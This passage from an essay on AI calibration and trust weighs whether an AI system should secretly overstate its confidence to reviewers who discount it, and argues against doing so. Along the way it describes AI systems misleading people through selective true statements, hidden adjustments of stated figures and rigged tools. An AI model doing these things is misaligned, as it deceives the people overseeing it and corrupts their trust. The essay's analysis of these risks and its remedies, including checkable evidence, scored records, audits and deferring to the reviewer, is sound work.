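| Reviewer | Belief after "90%" | Belief after "99.96%" |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts reports (β = 0.285) | 65% | 90% |
| Gives reports full weight | 90% | 99.96% |
| Has learned how much the system overstates, and still discounts | 54% | 65% |

The reviewer who gives the report full weight is now almost certain of something that is false one time in ten. If taking the payment system offline makes sense only when a flaw is more than 95% likely, she will take it offline when she shouldn't. Her expected squared error rises only from 0.09 to 0.10, but her expected logarithmic penalty rises from 0.33 to 0.77, which is worse than the 0.69 she would have had with no report. With a mixed audience, overstatement does harm on average if more than 27% of reviewers give the report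 full weight under the logarithmic score, or more than 86% under squared error. The case for overstating therefore depends heavily on how much damage results when a reviewer is almost certain and wrong.

The reviewer in the last row has compared the system's stated confidence with results. She doesn't need many results to notice the exaggeration, because there is an 88% chance that at least one of the first 20 reports of "99.96%" turns out wrong. She learns to read "99.96%" as 90%, and her old discount then takes her back to 65%, so the exaggeration has gained nothing. If she applies the same correction to an honest "90%", it moves her only to 54%. To get her to 90%, the system would now have to claim odds of about 560 billion to 1.

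A reviewer who learns the exact rule behind the exaggeration can reverse it in the same way, if the display shows enough digits. If the display rounds to whole percentages, findings of 90% and 95% would both appear as 100%, and she couldn't tell them apart. If she learns that the developer exaggerates but not by how much, she has reason to doubt the system's description of itself. That lowers τ, which limits how far any report can shift her belief.

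### The case for overstating and the replies

Overstatement can lead to better decisions now. Suppose the reviewer would take the payment system offline only if her own estimate were above 80%. Because she discounts what the AI system tells her, an honest "90%" leaves the payment system running, while an overstated figure gets it switched off, which is the right decision given the AI system's evidence. A defender of overstatement could add that words mean what the hearer takes them to mean. If she hears "99.96%" as 90%, then saying "99.96%" tells her 90%, much as with Sobel's inflated letters of recommendation.

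But readers of those letters know about the inflation. The reviewer discounts from habit or doubt, and doesn't know that the system has inflated its figures. Her belief about the code becomes accurate, but she is wrong about what the system found, because she takes its claim of near certainty as its actual estimate. If she passes the figure on to a colleague who doesn't discount it, the colleague will be wrong about the code too.

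Overstating also removes the protection that a reviewer's discounting gives her against an overconfident system. Suppose that when the system finds a 90% chance of a flaw, there is a flaw only 70% of the time. The honest "90%" leaves the discounting reviewer at 65%, close to the correct figure, while the exaggerated report takes her to 90%. The developer could calibrate the system first and then adjust its reports to each reviewer, but that requires an accurate value of β for each person, and the ChatBench estimate alone ranged from 0.22 to 0.37. Across that range, "99.96%" would take a reviewer to anywhere between 85% and 95%. As her trust changed, the developer would also have to keep adjusting the exaggeration without telling her, and anyone who needed to know how sure the system was could no longer find out by asking it.

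### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

One of the standards AI developers have written that bear on this choice is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. It describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. Under it, Claude should be calibrated, which includes conveying no more or less confidence than it has. Claude should also never try to create a false impression, whether through a false statement, a technically true one, selective emphasis or a misleading implication. It may influence beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments.

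Anthropic treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. Secretly adjusting figures to a reviewer's distrust would probably fail this test, even if, as a defender of overstatement might argue, "99.96%" conveys exactly 90% to a reviewer who discounts. Anthropic also favors strict honesty because Claude talks to so many people that a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

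The constitution's standard for trust closely matches the idea of calibrated trust. Anthropic considers it healthy to rely on an AI without checking every claim, as people rely on a good doctor, but only if the AI is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. Exaggeration may bring a reviewer's belief closer to what the evidence supports, but it doesn't make her trust respond to the system's reliability.

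OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

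The new version includes examples in which a lie or a hidden adjustment might seem helpful. In one, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user asks ChatGPT to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family and has to admit that it failed. It also shouldn't secretly slant its answers based on what it knows about the user. The example is political, but the same principle would seem to rule out adjusting stated confidence to a user's distrust.

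Claude's constitution and OpenAI's new Spec both describe aims. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of its constitution, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. A reviewer therefore can't take a published standard as proof that a system meets it.

### Whether a truthfulness standard makes true statements credible

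In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues proposed that outside institutions should require AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Certification bodies would assess systems, and adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements. People would then have a reason to believe what a certified system told them.

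The adjudicators would judge whether a statement is true, not what effects it has. Evans and colleagues argue that tracing harm is expensive and would miss people who never realise they were deceived. Judging truth also avoids having to decide what an AI system believes.

Critics object that a system can mislead people without a single negligent falsehood. It can choose which truths to tell, tell a suggestive story, or say something true that it predicts will lead the user to a false conclusion. It can also split a false claim into parts that are each just acceptable, possibly spread over several AI systems. Even claiming ignorance can mislead, because people may infer that a question is hard if a very capable system says it has no idea. If developers train a system in a way that rewards misleading users, ruling out falsehoods may only push it towards these other methods. Certification would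 then raise people's trust in the statements that mislead them.

The true remark about the payment code, which left out a login flaw, shows how this could happen. It lowered a trusting reviewer's estimate of the chance of any flaw from 10% to 5.3%. A reviewer who thought there was an even chance that the tool gives this reassurance whatever it finds would have lowered her estimate only to 7.7%. If a certificate removes her doubt, her estimate moves further from the truth, because there is a flaw.

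The objection also concerns who decides what is true. Assessors can penalise only what they recognise as false, so a developer does best by training its system to satisfy those assessors. If nearly everyone holds a comforting false belief, the assessors may hold it too. Evans and colleagues recognise the related danger that political interests could take control of the standard and use it for censorship or propaganda. They suggest targeting only egregious untruths, letting AI systems propose unconventional theories, and not tying adjudicators closely to past rulings.

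Critics of the standard also worry more about too much trust than too little. They argue that a company that ignores a good system loses money and has a reason to change, while a company that trusts a manipulative one may never notice. This is plausible over the long run, but commercial pressure rewards using AI, which is different from knowing when to believe it. It also does little for a reviewer who ignores a correct warning today.

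A standard can therefore make a particular claim more credible where adjudicators can check it. It gives much less reason to trust the overall impression left by a set of true claims, unless it also covers which claims are selected and what they imply. Evans and colleagues allow for adding honesty and harm to the standard later, though they consider these the hardest features to judge.

### Evidence she can check herself

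An honest system can often avoid the need for trust by giving the reviewer something she can test. Suppose again that 80% of flawed changes allow a working attack and no sound change does. If the system supplies an attack and she runs it successfully on her own machine, she knows the change has a flaw, whatever she thinks of the system. Her q and τ no longer affect her conclusion because she has observed the finding herself instead of relying on a message about it. Jaynes's sceptical colleagues likewise changed their minds by running his programs on their own data.

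A demonstration fails if the hearer can't judge what she sees. If the system also built the test environment and she can't inspect it, the demonstration is just another report, and it can persuade her only as far as she trusts the system's description. Quoted evidence helped fact-checkers when the AI was right, but many readers of AI explanations overlooked missing steps.

It also fails for flaws that nobody can demonstrate. Once she expects to see an attack, not seeing one lowers her estimate of the chance that the change is flawed from 10% to about 2%, even though a fifth of flawed changes allow no attack. No single test can prove that a change is sound, though one attack is enough to prove that it is flawed.

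### A scored record and outside verification

If the reviewer underrates how often the system is right, a record of its past reports and their outcomes can bring q closer to r. If she starts with the weights f(x) = 2x used in the simulations, q = 0.67 and a flag raises her belief from 10% to 18%. After she sees 20 scored reports, 18 of them right, q rises to 0.87 and a flag raises her belief from 10% to 43%.

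A useful record has to include outcomes that her own decisions would otherwise hide. The company could have an independent engineer inspect a random sample of changes, whether or not she approved them. The record should also show how often reports at each level of confidence were right. An average squared error would barely reveal the exaggeration from 90% to 99.96%, since it would rise only from 0.09 to 0.10.

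A good track record doesn't help a reviewer if it comes from easier cases than the one she is deciding. In one study, for example, participants followed an adviser with a perfect record on easier cases to a wrong answer on a harder one. A good record also doesn't help if the reviewer accepts that the system is accurate but discounts its reports out of habit.

Outside verification changes τ. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the vendor rigged the tool to flag everything. An auditor who passes every honest tool and catches four out of five rigged ones raises her trust in the description from 80% to 95%. A flag then takes her from 10% to 41%, compared with 27% before the audit. (A report against the suspected interest, such as a clearance from this vendor, has its full force without an audit.)

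If she thinks the auditor would pass any tool, she has no more reason to trust the audit than the vendor. The audit can also go out of date when the vendor updates the tool. And if the auditor tests only whether individual statements are true, the tool can still mislead her by choosing which true statements to show her.

### Disclosing selection and adding what she lacks

A speaker can correct false assumptions about how it chose its evidence by explaining the choice. The suspicious pattern lowered the reviewer's estimate because she thought the tool would have shown her any working attack. If the tool adds that it never tried an attack, and she believes this, the same pattern raises her estimate from 10% to 18%. The disclosure changes how likely she thinks it was that she would receive this message.

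A tool that had tried an attack and failed could give the same report to hide the failure. If the reviewer thinks this is as likely as not, the report moves her estimate only to 12%. A complete log that the tool can't edit would help, but she has to trust whoever keeps it. She also has to use what she learns. The fact-checkers saw that the AI had little confidence in its verdicts, but its reasoning still swayed them.

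A reviewer who double-counts shared evidence needs a different remedy. The system should concentrate on what she doesn't already know, which lowers the overlap λ. In Kong and colleagues' model, a tool that shared nine of its ten cues with the reviewer slightly lowered her accuracy from 76.0%. If all ten cues had been new, she would have reached 79.9% by giving its report full weight. Even at β = 0.285 she would have reached 78.1%, so new evidence can help without any increase in trust.

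To do this, the system has to find out what she knows, perhaps by asking for her assessment before giving its own. It should also tell her that it is leaving out the evidence they share, or she may think it found none. The approach fails when understanding the new evidence requires expertise she lacks, since she then has to take the system's word for what it means.

### Accepting her verdict

When none of this works, an honest system can state its disagreement and let the reviewer decide. This doesn't change her probability for a flaw or her q, τ and β, but accepting her verdict does protect the meaning of the system's later reports. Morris's adviser lied to preserve her own future influence, and a system willing to lose an argument has no such reason to slant its reports. Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, and lets it comply with a request while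 honestly expressing disagreement.

Deferring to a reviewer who ignores every flag from the original code tool adds 360 units of harm per 1,000 changes if the tool works as described. But if the tool really flags 60% of flawed changes and 40% of sound ones, deferring to her prevents 660 units. A company should therefore let the tool overrule her, rather than defer to her, only if it is more than about 65% sure that the tool works as described. The tool's own confidence can't decide this, because a bad tool might be just as confident.

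The system can still put its warning on record and, if the company allows it, ask for a second reviewer. If the flaw is later found, the recorded warning gives reviewers a reason to trust the system next time. That doesn't help when the first mistake is irreversible, so for such decisions the company has to settle in advance what happens when the reviewer and the system disagree.
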